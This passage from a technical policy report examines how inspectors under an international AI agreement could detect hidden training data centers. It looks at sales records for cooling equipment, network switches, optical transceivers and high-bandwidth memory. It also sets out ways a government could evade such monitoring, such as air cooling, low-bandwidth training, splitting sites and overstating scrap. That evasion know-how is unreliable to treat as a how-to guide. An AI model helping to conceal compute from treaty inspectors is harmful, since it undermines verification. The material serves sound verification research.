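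Sales records can also correct mistakes in the analysis of satellite images. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity partly from the number and size of the fans, and its method once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A sales record would have shown the model and its rated capacity. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Sales records could still show the cooling equipment bought for those buildings.

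### Avoiding liquid cooling altogether

A builder with H100s can cool them with air and never order a coolant distribution unit, but the site then needs more space. At 40 kW per rack, 150 MW of equipment fills 3,750 racks, compared with 1,154 at 130 kW. If each rack takes up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, the equipment needs about 11,000 square meters instead of 3,500. Even at 10 kW per rack, it would need 45,000 square meters, about half the floor area of the Memphis warehouse that xAI bought.

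The extra energy for air cooling is also fairly inexpensive. If server fans use 10 percent of the power and liquid cooling would save nearly all of that, air cooling uses about 15 MW more. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs $9 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the facility's $5.7 billion cost. Air-cooled sites may also need colder water from their chillers, but a government hiding a facility could easily afford that as well as the extra electricity.

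Builders have less choice about whether to use liquid cooling with newer hardware. Roland Berger's *Power not GPUs is the limiting factor for AI data centers* says that equipment designed for racks of 10 to 40 kW cannot support racks above 200 kW. But a hidden site may have only chips made before the agreement, and many of those can be air-cooled.

The possibility of air cooling greatly weakens any conclusion from a lack of orders. On the earlier assumption that 80 percent of hidden sites and 4 percent of factories buy coolant distribution units in bulk, finding no such order multiplies the odds that a suspicious building is a hidden site rather than a factory by 0.20 / 0.96, or about 0.21. If half the hidden sites use air cooling, the multiplier is 0.50 / 0.96, or about 0.52, so the odds fall only by about half.

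## Can network switches and optical transceivers reveal a training cluster?

A builder who cools H100s with air still has to connect them to one another. Training a large model requires much faster connections inside the data center than ordinary cloud work does, so orders for switches and transceivers might reveal a site that cooling orders don't.

### Why training needs so much bandwidth

Ordinary cloud servers mostly run separate jobs for separate customers, and much of their traffic goes to users or to storage. In training, thousands of chips work on one model. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different examples. In each step, every group calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients, and all the groups must average these before any of them can begin the next step.

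Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, each gradient takes two bytes, and each copy of the model is spread across 128 chips. Each chip then holds 6.25 gigabytes of gradients. A common method of averaging gradients across copies has each chip send about twice that amount, or 100 gigabits, at every step. At 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) per chip, this takes a quarter of a second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives that speed for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's clusters of H800s, a version of the H100 made for export. If eight chips instead shared one 25 Gbit/s link, which is enough for many ordinary servers, the exchange would take 32 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

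Large models also need chips to share the work within a single copy. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between chips, while expert parallelism puts specialized parts of the model on different chips. These chips exchange partial results many times in each step, so they need even faster connections.

Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* compares AI data centers with racks of ordinary processors. The 36-fold figure is a rough guide to how AI and ordinary data centers differ, and it comes from an executive who sells optical fiber.

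### Inside the rack, across the cluster and between sites

The fastest network connects chips in the same server or rack. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, copper cables join 72 chips. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts this network's speed at 7,200 Gbit/s per chip in each direction, nine times the 800 Gbit/s a GB300 chip has for reaching the rest of the cluster. Copper carries signals this fast for two meters at most, which limits the network to one or two racks.

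The back-end network connects chips across the cluster and contains most of the switches and transceivers. A separate front-end network connects the servers to storage and the outside world. In the GB300 cluster that Patel and colleagues model, the back-end network accounts for 85 percent of networking costs.

Links between sites use coherent transceivers, which pack more data into the light and can send it much farther. RCR Wireless' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026) reports that some models running at 800 Gbit/s reach more than 1,000 kilometers. Telecom companies also buy them, but an analyst at the market research firm Cignal AI said at the OFC optics conference that five or fewer cloud companies now spend more on optical equipment in North America than essentially everyone else combined.

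### How many switches and transceivers would the reference facility need?

A back-end network is non-blocking if all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. The usual design is called a fat tree. Suppose every switch has k ports. A switch in the bottom layer (a leaf) uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the layer above. A switch in the top layer (a spine) uses one port for each leaf, so a two-layer network can have at most k leaves. Each leaf serves k/2 chips, which gives a maximum of:

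k × k/2 = k²/2 chips

This full network has k leaves and k/2 spines, for a total of 3k/2 switches. Dividing by the number of chips gives 3/k switches per chip, so N chips need about 3N/k switches. With a third layer, the network can serve up to k³/4 chips, and N chips need about 5N/k switches.

A two-layer network of 128-port switches can serve only 8,192 chips, so the reference facility would need three layers. With 512-port switches, two layers can serve 131,072 chips. In this table, each of the 100,000 H100-equivalents counts as one chip with one network connection.

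| | 128-port switches | 512-port switches |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 2 |
| Leaf switches | 1,560 | 390 |
| Switches in higher layers | 2,340 | 195 |
| Total switches | 3,900 | 590 |
| Total ports | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Links | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Transceivers, if every link is optical | 600,000 | 400,000 |

Each layer adds 100,000 links, and each optical link needs two transceivers. The larger switches reduce the number of boxes by 85 percent but the number of ports by only 40 percent. As with cooling equipment, inspectors should therefore add up capacity, here the ports and their speeds, instead of counting boxes.

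Actual designs often mix switch sizes. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 GPUs with 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches, or 292 in total, while the formula gives 192 switches with 128 ports each. Each leaf in the cited design serves 32 GPUs. If the network is non-blocking, 8,192 links connect the leaves to the 36 spines, so each spine needs about 228 ports and must be much larger than a leaf.

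Teague and colleagues also expect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to need hundreds of leaf switches and dozens of spine switches. The spine estimate is probably too low for a non-blocking network, which would need about 195 spine switches even if each had 512 ports.

A builder can greatly reduce the number of transceivers by using two-port transceivers and by connecting servers to leaf switches with copper cables. The builder can also install half as many links above the leaf switches (2:1 oversubscription), but this slows training when many distant chips communicate at once.

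| Design | Transceivers, three layers | Transceivers, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking and fully optical | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Copper between servers and leaves | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Copper, and half the links above the leaves | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, with two-port transceivers | 100,000 | 50,000 |

So the same site might order from 50,000 to 600,000 transceivers. An inspector who found an order for 50,000 could not tell whether it was for a small cluster with many transceivers per chip or a large one with few.

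The optics would still be expensive. In Patel and colleagues' model, networking makes up 15 percent of the cost of a GB300 cluster with a three-layer network, and transceivers make up 60 percent of the networking cost, or 9 percent of the total. Epoch AI's cost model gives $3.9 billion for the reference facility's servers and network, so at that share the transceivers would cost about $350 million.

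### Nvidia's copper racks and Huawei's optical system

The network inside an Nvidia GB200 rack needs no optical transceivers, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, uses them even for its fastest network. Its 12 racks of chips and 4 racks of switches are too far apart for copper cables. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gbit/s in each system. That is 18 per chip, although the article's subtitle gives 14.

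In the paper by Zuo and colleagues, Huawei engineers describe the system's wiring. Each of the 48 servers contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to the second layer. That makes 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, or 14 per Ascend chip. *StrataCL* (2026) describes the same two-layer arrangement.

However, each link has two ends, so 14 links per chip would need 28 transceivers per chip if each end had its own. The figures agree if each 400 Gbit/s transceiver carries two of these links, which would mean 14 transceivers per chip and 5,376 in the fastest network. The other 1,536, or four per chip, probably serve the slower network that connects one CloudMatrix to another. The paper confirms the number of links, but the numbers of transceivers are estimates by Patel and colleagues.

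A CloudMatrix has almost twice the computing capacity of a GB200 rack, so it is roughly equivalent to two racks, which have 144 chips in total. At six transceivers per chip, as in the three-layer network above, the two racks would need 864 transceivers, an eighth as many as the CloudMatrix.

Patel and colleagues put the capacity of one CloudMatrix system at 300 petaflops (300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 16-bit calculations. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits, half its 8-bit rate, so one CloudMatrix equals about 300 H100s. The reference facility would need about 330 systems, containing 2.3 million transceivers in total. Developing Telecoms reports that Huawei shipped more than 300 of these systems, under the name Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, to more than 20 customers in 2025. Huawei's sales staff would therefore find a single order for 330 hard to overlook.

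Huawei accepted the cost of all these optics because each of its chips has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so the system needs more chips. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. A CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as a GB200 rack, which matters less in China, where electricity is plentiful.

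Another Huawei design, *UB-Mesh* (2025), connects many chips directly and uses switches only where needed. A country's usual network design therefore affects what it would buy for a hidden site, and inspectors can't apply one ratio of transceivers to chips everywhere.

### The makers of switches, transceivers and their parts

A transceiver contains a laser, a light detector and usually a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans up the electrical signal. Chinese companies dominate high-volume assembly and testing but need processors and lasers from elsewhere, according to Vallo's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*.

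| Product | Main manufacturers | Main location of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco; Huawei for its own systems | United States, China |
| Complete switches | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, Huawei | United States, China |
| Assembled transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Largely China |
| Lasers for fast transceivers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo | United States, Japan |
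| Signal processors | Marvell, Broadcom, Cisco (Acacia) | United States |

Innolight sold more than $5 billion of optics for data centers in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes Huawei's 128-port switches and optical modules, so a Chinese builder might not need to buy the finished equipment from a foreign supplier.

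The most restricted input is a kind of laser called an EML, which combines the light source and the part that encodes the data on one chip. Only a few companies can make it. The research firm TrendForce estimates that manufacturers can make 50.7 million EMLs and simpler continuous-wave lasers a month in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric account for 55 percent of the market. ServerNews' *Дефицит добрался и до лазеров* adds that laser makers outsource some of the crystal-layer growth to specialists such as IntelliEPI and VPEC.

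Inspectors would struggle to detect a single site from these narrow inputs. If each transceiver contains eight lasers, 600,000 transceivers use 4.8 million lasers, less than a tenth of one month's capacity. Laser and processor makers also sell mainly to transceiver manufacturers, so their records show which factory received the parts but not which data center received the finished product.

These records could help inspectors check a transceiver factory's reports. Most transceiver designs use one signal processor, so a factory that buys a million processors and reports making 800,000 transceivers should be able to show the other 200,000 processors in stock or as scrap. But this comparison would miss linear pluggable optics, which leave out the processor and rely on the switch chip to clean up the signal. CloudMatrix 384 uses such transceivers, so inspectors could not detect any of the 6,912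 in each system from processor sales.

### A small share of a fast-growing market

Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million transceivers of 400 Gbit/s or faster in the first quarter of 2026, up 145 percent from a year earlier, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Most were 800 Gbit/s models. Cignal AI expects shipments of 800 Gbit/s models to more than double in 2026 and shipments of 1.6 Tbit/s models to exceed 10 million. The reference facility's 600,000 transceivers would be about 3 percent of first-quarter shipments, and 100,000 transceivers would be about half a percent.

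Cignal AI estimates that more than 42 million transceivers of 400 Gbit/s or faster shipped in 2025, while Vallo, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, estimates more than 55 million. The difference of about 13 million is over 20 times the reference facility's largest order, so a material balance based on published market figures couldn't detect a hidden site. Even with mandatory reporting, a 1 percent error in 80 million annual shipments would be 800,000 transceivers, which is still more than that order.

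Transceivers are also hard to follow after the sale, because they are small and the buyer's own technicians can plug them in. Switches are easier to track because a site needs only hundreds or thousands of them, compared with hundreds of thousands of transceivers, and large buyers often want the maker's software updates and support. Someone building a hidden cluster could do without the support, at some risk to the network's reliability.

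### Delivery times in 2026

The longest waits are for components. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had reserved so much EML capacity that delivery times extended beyond 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company's optical products were sold out through early 2029 and new factories take three to five years to build. He has an incentive to tell investors that demand is strong, but Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Lumentum suggests the shortage is real.

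The research firm LightCounting forecast that laser shortages would ease by mid-2026, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. But in June, Cignal AI reported that component shortages were still keeping prices from falling as fast as usual.

Finished equipment arrives sooner. The network operator RETN warns that optical equipment that once took three months to arrive now takes 12 to 15, and occasionally 18, according to IT之家's *AI 热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半*, published in November 2026. ServerNews' *Рынок оборудования для оптических транспортных сетей вырос на 24 %* says that leading suppliers of equipment that connects sites are quoting delivery dates as late as 2028. Large buyers of fiber cable wait about 20 weeks and smaller ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

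These figures mostly describe telecom equipment and cable, so they are only a rough guide to waits for data-center switches and transceivers. With the same 12-week installation time and 26-week recognition delay as for transformers, a 12-month wait would give 52 + 12 − 26 = 38 weeks of warning. If an agreement reduced demand and the wait returned to three months, the site would start running a week before anyone recognized what the order was for.

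A hidden builder might wait longer than average while the shortage lasts. UDN's *2026年全球AI光收發模組市場估達260億美元 關鍵零組件吃緊成瓶頸* reports TrendForce's finding that Nvidia and other large companies are securing components through long-term contracts and relying less on one-off purchases. A new company without such a contract would have to wait for supply or buy from a dealer, who would probably notice a request for 100,000 transceivers. If the builder is a large cloud company, it could divert some of the equipment it receives under existing contracts.

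### Inference clusters and ordinary clouds

Companies also use these networks for inference, or running a trained model to answer users' requests. For example, Zuo and colleagues' paper on CloudMatrix 384 is about inference, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes using the system to offer models as a cloud service. An order for fast switches therefore doesn't show that the buyer intends to train models.

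This matters less if the agreement requires owners to declare all large AI sites, whatever their use. Inspectors would then check whether the equipment went to a declared site, and an unexplained order would be suspicious whatever the equipment was for. Ordinary cloud data centers are a larger source of false alarms, because their operators buy fast transceivers too. Inspectors who watched only the newest transceivers could miss a site with H100s, because it can use 400 Gbit/s models, which are common in ordinary clouds.

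The distinction between training and inference matters more when an owner declares a site for inference but secretly trains models there. An inference site can run many separate copies of a model, with little traffic between them. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek used groups of 144 H800s to generate responses and groups of 32 to process users' prompts. With groups of those sizes, 100,000 chips would form hundreds of groups, and the site might need only slow connections between most of them.

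A full set of spine switches at such a site would therefore justify questions, but the owner could have an innocent reason for installing them. Groups of chips that process prompts must send data to groups that generate responses, and a fast network lets the operator reassign any chip to any job. The switches are probably only weak evidence of training, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, especially if most inference sites already have fast networks.

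Repairs could provide later evidence. Teague and colleagues say technicians have to unplug and reseat transceivers, clean dust off fibers and replace failed links. They cite a Llama 3 training run at Meta that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on the full reference facility would have about 47 interruptions a day. Only some of these would come from the network, but the operator would need a stock of spare transceivers and might have to order more.

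### Putting the optics inside the switch

Ordinary transceivers plug into the front of a switch, 15 to 30 centimeters from its main chip. Co-packaged optics puts the parts that convert electricity to light beside the chip. The electrical signal then travels a much shorter distance, so the switch needs no separate signal processor for each link. Patel and colleagues estimate that this cuts the power needed for 800 Gbit/s of traffic from 16 or 17 watts to 4 or 5.

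Co-packaged optics would remove most of the transceiver order that inspectors could look for. In the two-layer network, 300,000 of the 400,000 transceivers plug into switches and the other 100,000 into servers. The builder would instead buy about 590 switches with the optics already inside, and would need separate transceivers only for the servers.

If the optics were built into the switch, the switch order would reveal more, because Nvidia and Broadcom lead in this technology, while ordinary transceivers are available from many manufacturers and dealers. Repairs would also be harder to hide. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) notes that operators can no longer replace the optical part separately, so they would have to obtain a new switch or send the old one for repair. But the same paper reports that links in Meta's tests went about five times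 as long between failures, so there would be fewer repairs.

Most builders can still choose ordinary plug-in transceivers. Patel and colleagues calculate that co-packaged optics saves at most 7 percent of a cluster's cost and 4 percent of its power, even when larger switches eliminate a network layer. They expect slow adoption across clusters because customers worry about repairs and about depending on one supplier. Cignal AI expects a modest start in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Vallo reports that Yole expects co-packaged optics to have no material effect on plug-in transceiver sales for three years.

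### Training with a slower network

All these estimates assume that chips across the whole cluster need to exchange data at every step. Low-bandwidth training methods instead let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their results.

In the earlier example, averaging over a shared 25 Gbit/s link took 32 seconds. If the groups average only once every 100 steps, that delay comes to 0.32 seconds per step, close to the quarter of a second that the fast network took. Averaging less often can make training less efficient, and the inefficiency tends to grow with the number of groups. A government that wanted to hide a site might accept that inefficiency.

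The effect on purchases depends on the size of the groups. If the reference facility's chips formed 13 groups of up to 8,192, each group could use a two-layer network of 128-port switches. The site would then need about 2,340 switches and 400,000 transceivers instead of 3,900 and 600,000. If each group had only 128 chips, it could use a single switch. The site would then need about 780 switches and 200,000 transceivers, or almost no transceivers if copper could reach every server. The front-end network could carry the occasional traffic between groups.

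Zuo and colleagues provide some support for a less extreme version of this design. They argue for combining two networks in a future design because most of the heavy traffic in training and inference stays within one CloudMatrix, and the ordinary data-center network could handle communication between systems for most AI work. This isn't a test of training a frontier model with rare averaging, but it suggests that a builder could do without a fast, non-blocking network across the whole site.

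The same methods would let a builder divide the chips among several smaller sites, and the links between sites would add very little to the order. A full set of gradients for the 400-billion-parameter model is 6.4 terabits, which one 800 Gbit/s link can carry in 8 seconds. Two sites that averaged every 100 steps could therefore use a single pair of coherent transceivers, the kind of order telecom companies place routinely.

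## What can shipments of high-bandwidth memory reveal?

Nearly all the chips that train frontier models contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a builder who splits a cluster among several sites or connects it with a slower network usually still needs HBM. Three companies make almost all of it, so inspectors could count HBM far more completely than chillers or transceivers. The count would show how many accelerators manufacturers could have made, but not where they were installed.

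### From memory wafer to accelerator

HBM is a stack of thin dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer makes the memory circuits on a silicon wafer, etches deep, narrow holes into it and fills them with copper. These filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers. A temporary carrier keeps the wafer from breaking while machines grind it to a thickness of tens of microns. Machines then cut the wafer into dies, and tiny solder bumps join each die to the one below. Stacks now commonly have 8 or 12 layers of memory.

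One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so small failure rates compound. For example, if each layer is attached without damage 97 percent of the time, a 12-layer stack survives 0.97¹² = 69 percent of the time. At 90 percent per layer, only 28 percent of stacks survive.

A packaging plant places the finished stacks beside the processor on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. These short wires move data much faster than the wiring on a circuit board. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this kind of packaging for frontier accelerators. Most HBM therefore passes through a few plants where inspectors could count it a second time.

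### Why three companies supply nearly all of it

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are also the three largest makers of ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue:

| Company | HBM, second quarter of 2025 | HBM, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
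| Micron | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT (China) | Not listed | Not listed | 10% |

A newcomer to high-bandwidth memory has to make advanced DRAM and then stack it with few failures. Among potential newcomers, only CXMT has more than about 2 percent of the DRAM market, and US export controls keep it from buying some of the best equipment.

HBM has been scarce for years. Lapedus wrote in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, after the third quarter of 2025, that suppliers had been sold out for some time and seemed to be sold out for 2026 too. The shortage may last, since IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028. During the shortage, a secret chip maker could get a large supply from these three companies only by taking it from known customers. An agreement that cut demand for AI chips would remove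 this obstacle by ending the shortage.

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of stacks shipped. IT之家 reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, mainly because prices had risen. Some analysts already estimate physical output. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), which is updated every quarter, covers each supplier's HBM output and its capacity for making through-silicon vias. Inspectors would need the suppliers' own shipment records for a more accurate count.

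In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and use 52 percent of the world's HBM. If each chip has eight stacks, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do, Nvidia will use about 47 million stacks and the world will use roughly 91 million. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out stacks lost during packaging.

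### How many accelerators can the memory supply?

The number of stacks sets an upper limit on the number of accelerators:

accelerators = stacks available × packaging yield / stacks per accelerator

Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80 percent for Huawei's chips, and the last column of this table uses that figure for every chip. An experienced packager would probably have a higher yield.

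| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips for the reference facility | Stacks per chip | Stacks in working chips | Stacks needed at 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 625,000 |
| Average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 | 3.9 | 25,600 | 8 | 205,000 | 256,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 127,000 | 8 | 1,010,000 | 1,270,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.505 | 198,000 | 4 | 792,000 | 990,000 |

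Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 per chip. Each of these chips uses more memory stacks than an H100, but matching the computing power of a group of H100s takes less than half as many stacks in total. Huawei's chips need about four or five times as many stacks as Nvidia's latest for the same computing power. If inspectors find that stacks are missing, they therefore also need to know which chips the stacks would fit to estimate how much compute could be hidden.

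### What could a 1 percent error hide?

A material balance for HBM would compare the number of stacks that suppliers shipped with the number in finished accelerators, packagers' inventories and scrap. One percent of 91 million stacks is 910,000, enough at an 80 percent yield for about 146,000 H100s or 91,000 chips with eight stacks each. The eight-stack chips, at 3.9 H100-equivalents each, would fill three and a half reference facilities.

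A single facility with Nvidia's latest chips would need about 0.28 percent of annual high-bandwidth memory output, so the error in counting shipments would have to be well below that. This may be achievable because memory stacks are separate, valuable items that a few suppliers sell to a few customers. But inspectors would have to count individual stacks. Suppliers and analysts often measure output in wafers or gigabytes, which don't correspond to a fixed number of stacks, since a 12-layer stack holds 50 percent more memory than an 8-layer one made from the same dies.

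Unfinished goods make the count harder. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. If that is typical worldwide, about 38 million stacks' worth of memory is in production at any time.

Exaggerating scrap would be an easier way to cheat. Suppose a packager receives 10 million stacks, enough for 1.25 million eight-stack packages. It reports a yield of 80 percent, or 1 million working chips, but its real yield is 82 percent. The 25,000 unreported chips would almost fill the reference facility, and a two-point difference in yield would not look strange.

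Inspectors could prevent this by examining failed packages and watching the packager destroy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar rule for broken and surplus chips, which count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction. The rule is meant for chips that owners already hold, but it would also suit packaging plants.

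HBM orders could also give a little warning. Five months is about 22 weeks, and operators typically deploy chips about 13 weeks after buying them. With the 26-week recognition delay used for transformers, the warning time is 22 + 13 − 26 = 9 weeks. A buyer who had to reserve memory a year ahead would give inspectors much more warning.

### Counting memory and processors together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Inspectors would monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic chips (the processors), then testing, packaging and assembly into servers. The paper's commentary suggests starting with these stages and with key inputs, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Plants where inspectors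 could not track the chips would have to stop making them.

Counting both memory and processors makes a false report harder to sustain. A Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. A packager that receives 2 million dies and 8 million stacks can make at most 1 million of these chips. If it reports 950,000, it should have 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks in storage or scrap. Anyone diverting finished chips would have to hide the absence of two dies and eight stacks for each chip.

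The treaty draft cites inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles leaving missile factories. Checking vehicles at the gate would do little at a memory plant because HBM stacks are so small. Each is about 11 millimeters square and less than a millimeter thick, so the 256,000 stacks for a reference facility would fit in a carry-on suitcase if packed without protection. Inspectors would need serial numbers, sealed shipping containers and access to the production line.

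### US export controls on HBM

The United States already restricts HBM sales to China, but it does so to limit China's production of AI chips rather than to account for every stack. In December 2024, it tightened controls on certain advanced HBM products bound for China, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The rules also apply to South Korean companies because their factories depend on US technology. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that the United States was still barring Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM into China.

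A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and mainly concerns finished chips. It requires a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. The rule excludes the export category for HBM, so it does not add to the earlier restrictions on memory sold separately.

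The rule may still affect HBM indirectly, through the companies that join it to processors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that fabricators and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted, and now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is not approved. A packager that has to investigate its customers could also tell an inspectorate who they are.

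Restrictions also push some buyers out of the official market. Reuters reports that Chinese chip makers increasingly seek HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Epoch AI tried to estimate this trade from unusually high monthly revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling to China. It assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and concluded that the HBM smuggled in 2026 could supply 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover only about 27,000. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and shipment records would be a much better basis for one.

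### How quickly could China end its memory shortage?

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 9 percent in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

HBM has been much harder for CXMT. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the plans, reported in October 2026 that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. HBM3E brings in most HBM revenue worldwide, but in testing CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. An inspector who knew only how many wafers CXMT processed would have trouble estimating its usable output, because a 30 percent yield produces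 50 percent more than a 20 percent yield.

Epoch AI treats HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, but only 240,000 of them with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. At 96 gigabytes each, those 240,000 chips hold 23 million gigabytes. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would hold about 1.7 billion gigabytes if each had 288, like Nvidia's B300. That is about 74 times as much, close to the 73-fold gap in usable HBM that Epoch AI reports.

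The 2028 forecast relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. The last two rows of this table count only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM per month, at year's end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing capacity per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
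| Nvidia's lead in total computing capacity produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Huawei's annual output in H100-equivalents | About 120,000 | About 1 million |
| Reference facility as a share of that output | About 80% | About 10% |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to improve faster than Huawei's, so the gap in total computing capacity narrows much more slowly than the gap in memory. But for detecting a hidden site, Huawei's own output matters more than how far it trails Nvidia. In 2026 a government could hardly divert enough Huawei chips for the reference facility without customers noticing, but by 2028 it would need only a tenth of them. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, and the facility would take less than 1 percent of that output.

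The 2026 figures may be too high for China. Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume and that CXMT's HBM3E was reportedly in an early run before full qualification. With a five-month lag, memory that CXMT starts making at the end of 2026 will go into chips in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate could still be right if CXMT had already been making enough of an older type of HBM, but a delay of several months seems quite likely.

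CXMT's ordinary memory business could make a secret HBM line harder to find. The company has three factories, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware reports expansion plans that could take the total past 600,000. A few thousand wafers a month for HBM would be a small part of that, and they go through many of the same steps as ordinary DRAM. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex for anyone to build. Their argument is weaker for an unreported HBM line inside a known memory factory, so inspectors would have to check the equipment used to make vias and stack dies.

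### Accelerators that memory records would miss

A complete HBM balance might show that 25,000 new chips are missing, but not which building they are in. Inspectors would still know roughly how large a site to look for, and could search for matching orders of power and cooling equipment.

Monitoring memory shipments also cannot detect accelerators built before the monitoring began. A government that left 100,000 old H100s out of its declaration would not need any new HBM for them. Loose HBM bought in advance could also go into new accelerators without showing up in later shipments, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the 2024 controls.

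Some new accelerators may not use HBM. Epoch AI reports that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, half its expected total. Epoch thinks these chips probably use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei as shipping HBM of its own design, without naming the manufacturer. The two accounts may partly be using different names for the same product, but an inspector who counts only conventional HBM could miss these chips.

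The 950PR has the same computing die as the 950DT, so 750,000 of them amount to about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026. That would be enough for almost four reference facilities. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 is another example. It uses graphics memory (GDDR7) and has about the same memory speed and low-precision computing speed as the 950PR.

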